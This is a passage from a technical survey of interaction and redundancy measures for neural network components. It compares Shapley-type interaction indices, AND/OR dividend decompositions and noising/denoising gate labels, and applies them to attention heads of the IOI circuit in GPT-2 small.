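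| Index | Distinguishing condition | Efficient? | Contexts with the most weight | Destination of a three-way dividend d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom | No | All sizes equally | d/3 to each component, d/2 to each pair |
| Shapley-Taylor | Interaction distribution | Yes | Small | d/3 to each pair |
| Faith-Shap | Best fit to v | Yes | Medium-sized | −d/6 to each component, d/2 to each pair |

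Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the Shapley-Taylor index with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 otherwise. The index gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, so the pair scores add up to c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. Faith-Shap also gives each pair c/2, but it lowers each feature's score to 1 − c/6 so that all the scores add up to 3 + c, the output with every feature present. If c is greater than 6, each feature gets a negative score even though adding it never lowers the output.

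Tsai and colleagues reply with a case where the Shapley-Taylor index does badly. Eleven components contribute nothing unless at least two are present. The score is then 1 for each component present, minus 0.1 for each pair because of overlap. In any context with two or more other components, the pair difference is −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1, which would make mildly redundant components look complementary. The last two values are too high because the first two components added do depend on each other, and these indices give more weight than Faith-Shap to such nearly empty contexts.

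This matters for ablation because a transformer with almost all of its heads removed is far from normal operation. In a model with 144 heads, the Shapley-Taylor index gives the context with no other heads 143 times as much weight as the context with all of them. The other two indices are better suited to finding heads that can stand in for one another in a mostly working network. Efficiency is less important for interactions than for single scores, since the sign of an interaction doesn't depend on what the scores add up to. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads, so any of these indices requires sampling.

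### Three substitutes, and a vote

With three components, each pair has only two contexts, one with the third component ablated and one with it in place. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap weight the two equally, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives 2/3 to the context with the third component ablated and 1/3 to the other.

| | Three substitutes | Two-out-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|
| Pair difference with the third component ablated | −1 | +1 |
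| Pair difference with the third component in place | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | −1/2 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | −2/3 | +1/3 |

In the first game, any one component is enough. All the indices correctly give negative scores, even though removing any two components from the intact network does not affect performance. Like Shapley values, these scores shrink as the number of copies grows. With k perfect substitutes, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair −1/(k − 1) and the Shapley-Taylor index gives −2/k. For ten copies, these are about −0.11 and −0.2, so a weak negative score may come from a strong mechanism with many copies.

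In the vote, the answer requires any two of the three components. Two components are partners when the third is ablated, because both must be present, and substitutes when the third is in place, because either one completes the majority. The Shapley interaction index averages these cases, +1 and −1, to 0, which is also the score for two components that don't interact. The recursive axiom gives the same result. The Shapley value of i is 1/2 with j in place, when i and k form an OR pair, and also 1/2 with j ablated, when they form an AND pair, so the difference is 0.

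Dhamdhere and colleagues find the 0 unexpected and consider the Shapley-Taylor score of 1/3 more sensible, because a majority vote depends entirely on interaction. But a positive score would mislead someone looking for redundancy. Removing one component from the intact network doesn't reduce performance, while removing two eliminates it, which is how substitutes behave. The index is positive only because it gives the nearly empty context twice the weight of the intact one.

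Reporting the two contexts separately would avoid the problem, and so would adding a score for the group of three. That score is the change in the pair difference when the third component is restored, which is −1 − (+1) = −2 for the vote. A nonzero value means that the pair score has averaged over contexts in which the pair interacts differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the −2 "a non-intuitive number", and its sign is easy to misread. Three perfect substitutes are fully redundant, but their three-way score is 0 − (−1) = +1. The sign for perfect substitutes alternates with group size (−1 for two, +1 for three, −1 for four), so the rule that negative means redundant holds only for pairs.

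### The three-way XOR

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a better average won't solve this, because a single signed number can't represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once. They prove that pair scores fail for the three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing two of the inputs gives no information about the output, because the third can still flip it.

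Suppose we score the inputs to a three-bit parity function, replacing absent inputs with random bits and taking v(S) to be the expected output. This is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present, when it becomes the true 0 or 1. For any pair, the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects is therefore 0 when the third input is absent, and +1/2 or −1/2 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to +1/4 or −1/4, so its pair scores include part of a three-way effect that looks like a pair effect. Indices such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap instead assign the whole effect to the group of three and give every pair 0.

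The pairwise scores are zero only if the experimenter computes the indices up to groups of three, in which case the missing effect appears in the three-way score. If the experimenter stops at pairs, as is common, the formulas above give ±1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and ±1/4 for Faith-Shap.

The varying sign also comes from the choice of score. If v is the raw output, the interaction is positive when the correct output is 1 and negative when it is 0. If v is minus the squared error instead, restoring the last input always improves the score by 1/2, and the Shapley interaction index is +1/4 for each pair on every input. The sign is then correct, but the pairwise values still don't show that a third input is necessary.

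Aghilar and colleagues describe the result as "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same failure wherever all the effects belong to groups of three or more. The two-out-of-three vote is outside that class, since two components can produce the answer by themselves, but its pair scores can still cancel. More broadly, no summary can encode three independent quantities in one number. The theorem doesn't show how often this causes mistakes about real heads, which is an empirical question.

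### Splitting a component's gains into three parts

Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting three numbers per component. They consider the component's gain, v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), over all coalitions C that exclude it, and take three values from the list: the minimum gain, the maximum gain and the standalone gain, which is what the component adds when all the others are ablated. Then:

- unique part = minimum gain
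- redundant part = standalone gain − minimum gain
- synergistic part = maximum gain − standalone gain

The three parts add up to the maximum gain. The unique part is the minimum gain, which MinShap uses as its entire score. The redundant part measures how much other components can reduce the gain this component achieves alone, and the synergistic part measures how much they can increase it.

| Game | Minimum | Standalone | Maximum | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
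|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three substitutes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-way XOR (squared error) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The split separates OR from AND and gives a clear result for the XOR. It does not handle the vote, which gets the same numbers as an AND pair even though the intact network can lose any one component without losing performance. The formula counts redundancy only as a reduction from a component's standalone gain, and a component in the vote has no standalone gain.

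The same thing happens when two substitutes depend on a third component. Suppose A and B can each produce the answer, but only if C is present. A adds 1 to {C} and nothing to any other coalition, so its standalone gain is 0, its redundant part is 0 and its synergistic part is 1. The pair difference for A and B is −1 when C is present, which does reveal the substitution. The name movers in the IOI circuit resemble A and B because they depend on the S-inhibition heads.

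Aghilar and colleagues also compute pair synergy, the largest positive pair difference in any context, and pair redundancy, the magnitude of the most negative one. For the vote, both equal 1, which correctly shows that the pair is synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others. No signed average can show this.

The only test of the method with a known answer used a small network trained on eight input features: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a feature that contributes alone, and a group of three that work only together. The estimated unique parts correlated with the true roles at 0.98, and pair synergy at 0.91. The correlations for redundancy were much lower, at 0.26 for pairs and 0.19 for single features, and the single-feature figure varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.46). The evidence that the method identifies synergy is therefore good, but it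 was poor at finding redundant features in this test.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues' main test on a language model used ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. Ten heads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, few enough to measure every one. They replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over 30 sentences with unrelated names, left the model's other 134 heads in place, and averaged the logit difference over 30 IOI sentences. They repeated this with five samples of sentences. The whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

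These are the results for the three name movers, in units of logit difference. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Standalone gain | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.153 | 0.191 |
| 9.9 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 | 0.783 |

Restoring head 9.9 or 10.0 when all ten heads are ablated slightly lowers the logit difference, but in the most favourable coalition they add 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The likely reason is that, with all four S-inhibition heads ablated, little turns a name mover's attention away from "John", so it may promote the wrong name as readily as the right one.

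Aghilar and colleagues conclude that measuring one head at a time misses heads such as 9.9 and 10.0. Their single-head measure, the standalone gain, starts from a network with all ten heads ablated. This is closer to denoising than to the usual single-ablation effect, so a small gain doesn't show that removing the head from the intact network would have a small effect. They report that the standalone gain ranks heads exactly as activation patching does (correlation 1.000), but also say the two quantities are the same by definition, so the agreement is not evidence that the method works.

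Head 9.6 has a redundant part of 1.368, but at most 0.153 of that can be substitution. This is the head's standalone gain, and a pure substitute can lose no more than that, because it adds nothing once another head does the job. The remaining 1.214 is harm, and comes from a coalition in which restoring 9.6 lowers the logit difference. The split counts both substitution and harm as redundancy. For 9.9, the whole redundant part is harm, since the head had no positive standalone gain to lose. Aghilar and colleagues explain the negative minimum of 9.6 by describing it as a backup name mover, but their own tables list it as a regular name mover.

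The pair results are easier to interpret. The table shows pair synergy and pair redundancy, averaged over all pairs with the given roles. The last two columns come from a second experiment on all 26 heads of the circuit.

| Roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
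| Previous-token and induction | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

The ten-head results for pairs with different roles agree well with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Heads that act in sequence, such as previous-token and induction heads or induction and S-inhibition heads, score as partners, while duplicate-token and induction heads, which produce the same signal, score as substitutes. This agreement is the strongest evidence that pair differences recover real structure, because Wang and colleagues identified the roles by other methods. However, some of these rows are based on a single pair, such as heads 3.0 and 5.5 in the duplicate-token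 and induction row. With twelve pairs in the larger experiment, redundancy exceeds synergy only slightly.

The results for pairs with the same role are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that redundancy would dominate within the name movers and within the S-inhibition heads, and report that it did. But in their ten-head figures, synergy is larger than redundancy in both groups. Redundancy is larger only with 26 heads, and only narrowly. Another figure looks wrong. They give heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.19, but the average excess for the four pairs of that type is 0.38.

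Part of the difficulty is that synergy and redundancy depend on extreme values. In the ten-head experiment, each pair of heads has 256 contexts, and a single context can determine the pair's synergy or redundancy, however far it is from normal operation. Noise makes this worse. If two heads don't interact at all, their true pair difference is 0 in every context, but with noisy measurements the largest of the 256 estimates will be above 0 and the smallest below it, so the pair appears to have both synergy and redundancy. For single heads, Aghilar and colleagues show that if every coalition's score is accurate to within ε, the unique part can be off by 2ε and the other two parts by 4ε. Averages such as the Shapley interaction index are less affected by noise because independent errors partly cancel.

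Measuring the four coalitions in a pair difference on the same samples can reduce noise. For the 45 pairs among the ten heads, this reduced the variance by factors of 108 to 9,807 compared with independent samples and the same amount of compute. The method helps when scores are more strongly correlated between coalitions that differ by one component than between coalitions that differ by two. The three-way XOR doesn't meet this condition, and its variance rose slightly.

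Extremes are also hard to find by sampling. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million coalitions, including every coalition from the ten-head experiment with the other 16 heads in place. The true minimum therefore can't be higher in the larger experiment, and the true maximum can't be lower. But the reported minimum for head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061, and the average synergy of the same six S-inhibition pairs fell from 0.200 to 0.148. Unless the two experiments used noticeably different sentences, the larger one missed some of the most extreme coalitions. Missing a head's minimum makes the head look less replaceable than it is.

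The larger experiment included six of the backup name movers. Their redundant parts range from 0.02 to 0.19, compared with 0.76 for head 9.6, so ranking heads by redundancy would put the backups near the bottom. All six have negative standalone gains, so their redundant parts, like that of 9.9, measure only harm. A backup can work when the S-inhibition heads are present and the name movers are absent, and the three-part split counts its gain in that state as synergy.

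## Splitting the output into AND and OR terms

A decomposition into AND and OR terms rewrites the value function v as a list of effects, each belonging to one group of components. The list shows which groups produced a component's contributions, whereas an average, minimum or maximum of those contributions does not. It can be as long as the table of coalitions it replaces, so it helps only if most of its entries are close to zero.

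### Dividends

The AND terms are the dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. The dividend d(S) of a group S is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller groups inside S. Inclusion and exclusion gives it directly:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set.

For one component, this is v({A}) − v(∅). For two components, it is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅), the pair difference with every other component ablated. The signs keep alternating for larger groups.

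Dividends add up to v:

v(S) = Σ d(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Substituting the first formula into the second shows why. The score v(U) of any smaller coalition U then appears once for every set between U and S, half the time with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only v(S) remains. Each dividend behaves like an AND because it counts towards the score only when every member of its group is present. For the unequal substitutes A and B, which score 1.0 and 0.8 alone and 1.0 together, the dividends are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.8 for the pair.

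The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. Because the Shapley value is additive, each dividend can be treated as a separate game whose value is d(S) when all of S is present and zero otherwise. In a random ordering, the member restored last gets all the credit for d(S), and each member is equally likely to be last. A's Shapley value in the example is therefore 1.0 − 0.8/2 = 0.6, as before. Other scores assign different shares of the same dividends. The last column below applies each rule to one of three perfect substitutes, whose dividends are +1 for each component, −1 for each pair and +1 for the group of three.

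| Score of component A | Share of the dividend of a group of m that includes A | One of three substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring A to a fully ablated network | All if m = 1, otherwise none | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/m | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3 |
| Single-ablation effect | All | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

Removing A from the intact network deletes every term that includes A, and large terms can cancel to give an effect of 0. Ablating other components first deletes some of the cancelling terms, so removing A afterward can reveal a backup.

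### Seven AND terms or one OR term

Three substitutes have a simple relationship, but describing it takes seven nonzero dividends. With k substitutes the number is 2ᵏ − 1, so ten copies of one head would produce 1,023.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add terms that count as soon as any member of the group is in place. For a non-empty group S, the OR term is

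o(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

and the score of a coalition S is v(∅) plus the OR terms of all groups that share at least one member with S. Three substitutes then need a single OR term of +1 for the group of three, and all the others are 0.

The formula for OR terms is the dividend formula with "in place" and "ablated" swapped and the sign reversed. Dividends are computed by adding components to the fully ablated network, and OR terms by removing them from the intact one. The OR term of one component is its single-ablation effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and the OR term of a pair is minus the pair difference in the intact network. For the unequal substitutes, the OR terms are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for the pair. Either component can supply 0.8, and only A can supply the other 0.2, which is easier to see from these terms than from the dividends of 1.0,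 0.8 and −0.8.

Using only OR terms would still require many terms for groups whose components are all necessary. A group of three such components has one AND term but seven OR terms. A network that has both redundant groups and groups of this kind therefore needs both AND and OR terms.

### Choosing among the possible splits

To use both, one divides the score of every coalition into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S), and computes dividends from the first and OR terms from the second. Li and Zhang write the parts as ½v(S) + p(S) and ½v(S) − p(S), with one free number p(S) per coalition. Every choice of these numbers reproduces v exactly, so v alone does not determine the split.

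Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give an example with five binary variables:

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) + (x₂ and x₃) + (x₃ and x₄) + (x₄ or x₅).

As written, the function has three AND terms and one OR term. But "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ and x₅), so six AND terms describe it equally well.

Li and Zhang choose the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR terms. Minimising the number of nonzero terms would be more direct, but it is a much harder optimisation problem. The sum cannot be smaller than v(N) − v(∅), because every term contributes to the output of the intact network and only the constant contributes when all components are ablated. For three substitutes, the single OR term reaches this limit of 1, while the seven dividends total 7. In the example of Chen, Lou and colleagues, the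 mixed description reaches the limit of 4, and the six AND terms total 6.

The preference for a small total doesn't always settle the matter. The two-out-of-three vote has at least three minimal descriptions:

| Description of the vote | Terms | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | +1 for each pair, −2 for the group of three | 5 |
| OR terms only | +1 for each pair, −2 for the group of three | 5 |
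| Mixed | +1 for each component, −1 for an AND of all three, −1 for an OR of all three | 5 |

The lowest possible total for any split of the vote is 5. These three splits have that total, and so does any weighted average of them. An optimiser could return any of these splits, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each.

Ties like this may be common in real networks. Chen, Lou and colleagues minimised the total twice for the same sentence and BERT language model, starting from different initial values. Only 21 percent of the 100 strongest terms appeared in both results. They attribute the difference to separate local minima, but this objective is convex, so it has none. Either the two results tied for the minimum, or the optimiser stopped before reaching it.

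Their remedy is to look for terms shared by two networks trained on the same task, such as BERT-base and BERT-large. This works for the words of a sentence, which both networks receive, but not for attention heads, because no head in one network corresponds to a particular head in the other. A closer equivalent for heads would be to require that terms recur across many sentences in one network.

Large groups also amplify noise. If each measured score has an independent error with variance σ², the dividend of a group of m has variance 2ᵐσ², because it adds up 2ᵐ scores. The standard deviation for a group of ten is 32 times that of a single measurement. Li and Zhang therefore let the reconstruction miss each score by up to 5 percent of v(N) − v(∅), which removes many small terms.

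### How many terms real networks need

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done most of the empirical work on whether such a list is ever short enough to read. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) computed dividends for many kinds of network and found that 10 to 100 dividends were usually enough to approximate the output on all masked versions of an input. The number depends on the baseline that replaces a masked variable. They adjusted the baselines to make the list shorter, so the sparsity is partly a result of how they measured it.

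*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, masking subsets of ten words in each. A dividend was counted as salient if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest one. Of 1,024 possible terms, an average of about 29 were salient in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B. The counts varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B.

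The same paper proves an upper limit on the number of salient dividends under three conditions:

- Groups above some fixed size have no dividends.
- The average score rises as more variables are in place.
- The average score falls no faster than a power of the fraction of variables left in place.

The second condition held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences, and the rest had somewhat longer lists. The proven limits were about 184 to 293 terms, well above the real counts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, add that short lists of small groups are a product of training. Untrained networks mainly have dividends for medium-sized groups. Training first removes these dividends and later builds up those for larger groups again, around when the network begins to overfit.

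Ren, Gao and colleagues list redundancy among the exceptions to the theorem. A large group of substitutes breaks the first condition because all its subsets, including the largest, have nonzero dividends. Their example is a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. The theorem is therefore least useful for the components that single ablation misses, unless OR terms account for the redundancy first.

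### From words to components

All these counts concern input variables (words, image patches or clusters of points in a 3D shape), so they do not show that the dividends of attention heads are sparse. Masking half the words of a sentence still gives the model an incomplete sentence to process, but ablating half the model's heads may stop it from working at all. The third condition assumes that no such sudden failure occurs.

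Studies that decompose the joint effects of components are rare. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues looked for interactions among the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They found that interactions between heads in the same layer matter more in deeper layers, and that accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than modeling each head's effect separately did.

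Butler and colleagues use Fourier coefficients instead of AND and OR terms. Each coefficient compares the average score when an even number of a group's members are in place with the average when the number is odd. For a pair, the coefficient equals a quarter of the average pair difference when each of the other components has a 50% chance of being in place. Like the Banzhaf value, it therefore describes a network with about half its components ablated, whereas a dividend describes one with every component outside the group ablated. A group of k components in an AND or OR relationship has a nonzero coefficient for each of its 2ᵏ subsets, so this method treats the two kinds of group alike but doesn't reduce either to one term.

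*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. Its value function is the entropy, or unpredictability, of which token each head attends to most, and it involves no ablation. The dividends therefore measure how similar the attention patterns are. Two heads with similar patterns may write different information, so one may be unable to replace the other. The formula for pairs also has the opposite sign to the paper's own general definition, which makes the reported signs hard to compare with other results.

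A direct test is possible for a small set of components. Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads in the IOI circuit, which is enough to compute every dividend and OR term among those heads.

### Averaging over inputs

A dividend depends on the fixed value that replaces each ablated activation. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) avoids choosing a fixed value by replacing an activation with its value on another input drawn at random, and averaging over the draws.

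Suppose the output is f(x, y), where x and y are what two components contribute on a given input. The simplest interaction term, the generalized covariance, compares two averages:

K = (average of f when x and y come from the same input) − (average of f when x and y come from separately drawn inputs).

If f multiplies x by y, K is the ordinary covariance. Suppose components A and B are duplicates that always carry the same bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

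| Output | Average with the same input | Average with separate inputs | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signs match those of the pair difference, but K also depends on how the two signals vary together. If A and B carried independent bits, drawing them separately would change nothing, and K would be 0 in all three rows. A value of 0 therefore doesn't mean that A and B affect the output separately.

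The Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition extends K to more components. It expresses the average output as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the components into blocks. Components in the same block share an input, and different blocks have different inputs. Two components can be divided in two ways, three in five ways, and ten in 115,975 ways, far more than the 1,024 coalitions of ten components.

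The Generalized Wick Product Decomposition describes the output on one particular input instead of the average. For two components, its interaction term is

f(x, y) − (average of f over x) − (average of f over y) + 2 × (average with separate inputs) − (average with the same input),

where "average over x" keeps y at its actual value, and the reverse. If each component could take only one replacement value, every average would use that value and the expression would reduce to the ordinary dividend of the pair.

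MacLeod and colleagues prove that the Wick term always averages to zero over the inputs, so one has to look at it input by input. In the example with duplicate bits, it is zero on every input for both the AND and the OR, because it measures only how far an input's interaction departs from the usual one, and the redundancy there is always present. In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest using the Wick term to flag new data on which a model's parts interact in an unfamiliar way. The average term K is more suitable for finding redundant heads.

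The post also interprets the experiment on name movers and their backups as a rough estimate of K, although Wang and colleagues mixed two kinds of replacement. Treating components as separate inputs means imagining a copy of the network in which each path reads its own copy of the sentence. A check that takes less compute is to compare joint and separate losses, as for pairs, but with several heads at once. A difference doesn't show which heads interact, and the losses may match only because the interactions cancel.

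### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers who search for circuits usually don't have the compute to measure many coalitions. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead use two tests per edge, where an edge carries the output of one component (the sender) to a later one (the receiver). The edges entering a receiver form an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes separately.

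Their toy network has two heads feeding one receiver. Each head sends 1 in the AND and OR versions, and the two heads send 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER version. An ablated edge sends 0. ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's output for total input x | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(x) |
| Both edges clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only the first edge clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
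| Only the second edge clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither edge clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from noising the first edge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change from denoising the first edge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows follow the same pattern as for whole components: noising finds AND edges and misses OR edges, while denoising does the reverse. ADDER edges change the output in both tests. Comparing the two resulting circuits therefore separates the gates:

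- AND edges appear only in the noising circuit.
- OR edges appear only in the denoising circuit.
- ADDER edges appear in both.

Denoising one edge measures that edge's own dividend, and noising it measures the sum of all dividends that include it. With two edges, the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the pair difference, whose sign distinguishes the three gates.

This sorting is exact when the experimenter tests each edge with all the others in their original state. Many search methods instead make permanent changes as they go. Removing the first edge of an OR gate has no effect, so a greedy search with noising leaves it out. The second edge is then essential, so the search keeps it. Denoising finds both edges. The rule therefore labels the removed edge OR and the kept edge ADDER, because the kept edge appears in both circuits. AND gates are mislabeled in the same way when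 the greedy search uses denoising.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues applied the scheme to GPT-2 small with three search methods. ACDC is a greedy search, EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which edges to keep. The tasks were IOI, completing a year range such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". The circuits had 100 to 5,000 edges.

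They judged a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output on its own, and complete if removing it from the model destroys performance. An OR gate works as long as one of its edges remains, so faithfulness requires only one edge from each OR gate, while completeness requires all of them. An AND gate needs all its edges to work, so faithfulness requires all of them and completeness requires only one.

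The results mostly agree with this reasoning. Removing a circuit found by combining noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising because it tests each edge with all the others intact. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. EAP was an exception because its noising circuits lack even the one edge per OR gate that faithfulness requires.

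The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits for each setting and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 500-edge IOI circuits, the noising circuits disagreed on more edges than the combined ones did: about 15 more with ACDC, 45 with EdgePruning and 2 with EAP. This fits the explanation that ACDC and EdgePruning pick an arbitrary edge from each OR gate.

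To check the labels, they removed one or two edges entering the same receiver. Removing a second AND edge added little damage. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result was expected because the noising test had already selected edges that have little effect on their own. The AND result is better evidence for the labels because the sorting had not used joint removals.

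The gates that ACDC found in the IOI task also match the head roles that Wang and colleagues described. AND gates mostly join edges from heads with different roles, such as duplicate-token and previous-token heads feeding an induction head. OR gates mostly join edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates often involve MLPs, and the three name movers feed the final output through an ADDER gate.

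That last label is compatible with the small loss from ablating all three name movers, because the two experiments remove different things. Ablating the edge from a name mover to the output removes the head's direct effect, but later heads still receive its normal activation, so the backups have no missing signal to respond to. Ablating the whole head removes the direct effect and also changes what later heads receive. Gates describe how a receiver combines its inputs, but they don't show how the network will compensate when a component is removed.

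ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. AND and OR gates contributed less, in roughly equal amounts. The proportions of the three edge types depended on the search method, so they are not a reliable estimate of how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each type, EAP found few OR edges, and EdgePruning found few AND or OR edges.

### Matching the two circuits

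The labels also depend on how many edges each circuit includes. If the noising circuit is larger, it contains weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule labels these AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, its extra ADDER edges are labeled OR. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a 100-edge noising circuit for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. They found the errors acceptably low when the circuits were about the same size, so they matched the sizes throughout.

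If two circuits have the same number of edges, the number of edges found only in the first equals the number found only in the second, so the rule must yield equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the network contains. This could partly explain ACDC's even proportions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to ACDC keeping every edge above a threshold.

Even with perfect matching, the labels of unequal substitutes can depend on the threshold. If the pair from the earlier example are two edges, the stronger edge has a noising effect of 0.2 and a denoising effect of 1.0, while the weaker one has effects of 0 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1 in both tests, the stronger edge counts as ADDER and the weaker as OR. With a threshold of 0.3, both count as OR. The AND–OR split avoids choosing a threshold by giving 0.2 to the stronger edge and 0.8 to the pair.

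### A vote among three edges

Adding one more ReLU to the toy receiver produces a gate outside the scheme. Suppose three heads each send 1 and the receiver outputs ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), where x is the total input. The output is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and 1 when x is 2 or 3, so the gate is a two-out-of-three vote.

Noising or denoising a single edge of the vote does not change the output, as with whole components. So neither circuit includes any of the three edges, and the rule classes them as irrelevant even though the whole output depends on them. The combined method adds the noising and denoising effects, but the sum is still 0.

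A greedy search finds part of the gate. With noising, it removes the first edge, then keeps the other two because both are now necessary. With denoising, it leaves the first edge clean, then keeps the other two because either one would now complete the majority. If both searches test the edges in the same order, both circuits contain the same two edges, which are labeled ADDER, and the first edge gets no label. If the orders differ, one edge can be labeled AND, another OR and the third ADDER, even though all three have the same function.

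Ablating two edges together detects the two-of-three vote, because noising any two reduces the output from 1 to 0 and denoising any two raises it from 0 to 1. For a receiver with 100 incoming edges, this requires 4,950 pair tests in each direction instead of 100 single-edge tests. Pair tests would still miss a gate that needs any three of five edges.

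## Choosing the components, the output score and the ablation baseline

To measure the value function v(S) on a real network, an experimenter has to decide which parts count as components, how to score the output, and what replaces an ablated activation. Each decision can change a component's Shapley value in the same network, and even the sign of an interaction.

### Components

Suppose A and B are substitutes, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A is an MLP layer and the experimenter splits it into two components, A₁ and A₂, the new scores depend on how the two halves perform A's function.

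| How the halves of A work | A₁ | A₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either half can do the whole job | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each half supplies half of the score | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The job requires both halves | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

If either half of A can do the job alone, B's Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as it did when A had an exact copy. If the job requires both halves, B's value rises to 2/3, because B gets credit in every ordering except those where both halves come before it. The single-ablation effect of B is 0 in every row, because ablating B alone leaves all of A intact. Only scores that use other coalitions depend on how finely the experimenter divides A.

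Ablating large components can also hide redundancy. If A and B are groups of neurons in the same layer and the experimenter ablates only whole layers, that layer gets a score of 1 and the results don't show that half of it was redundant.

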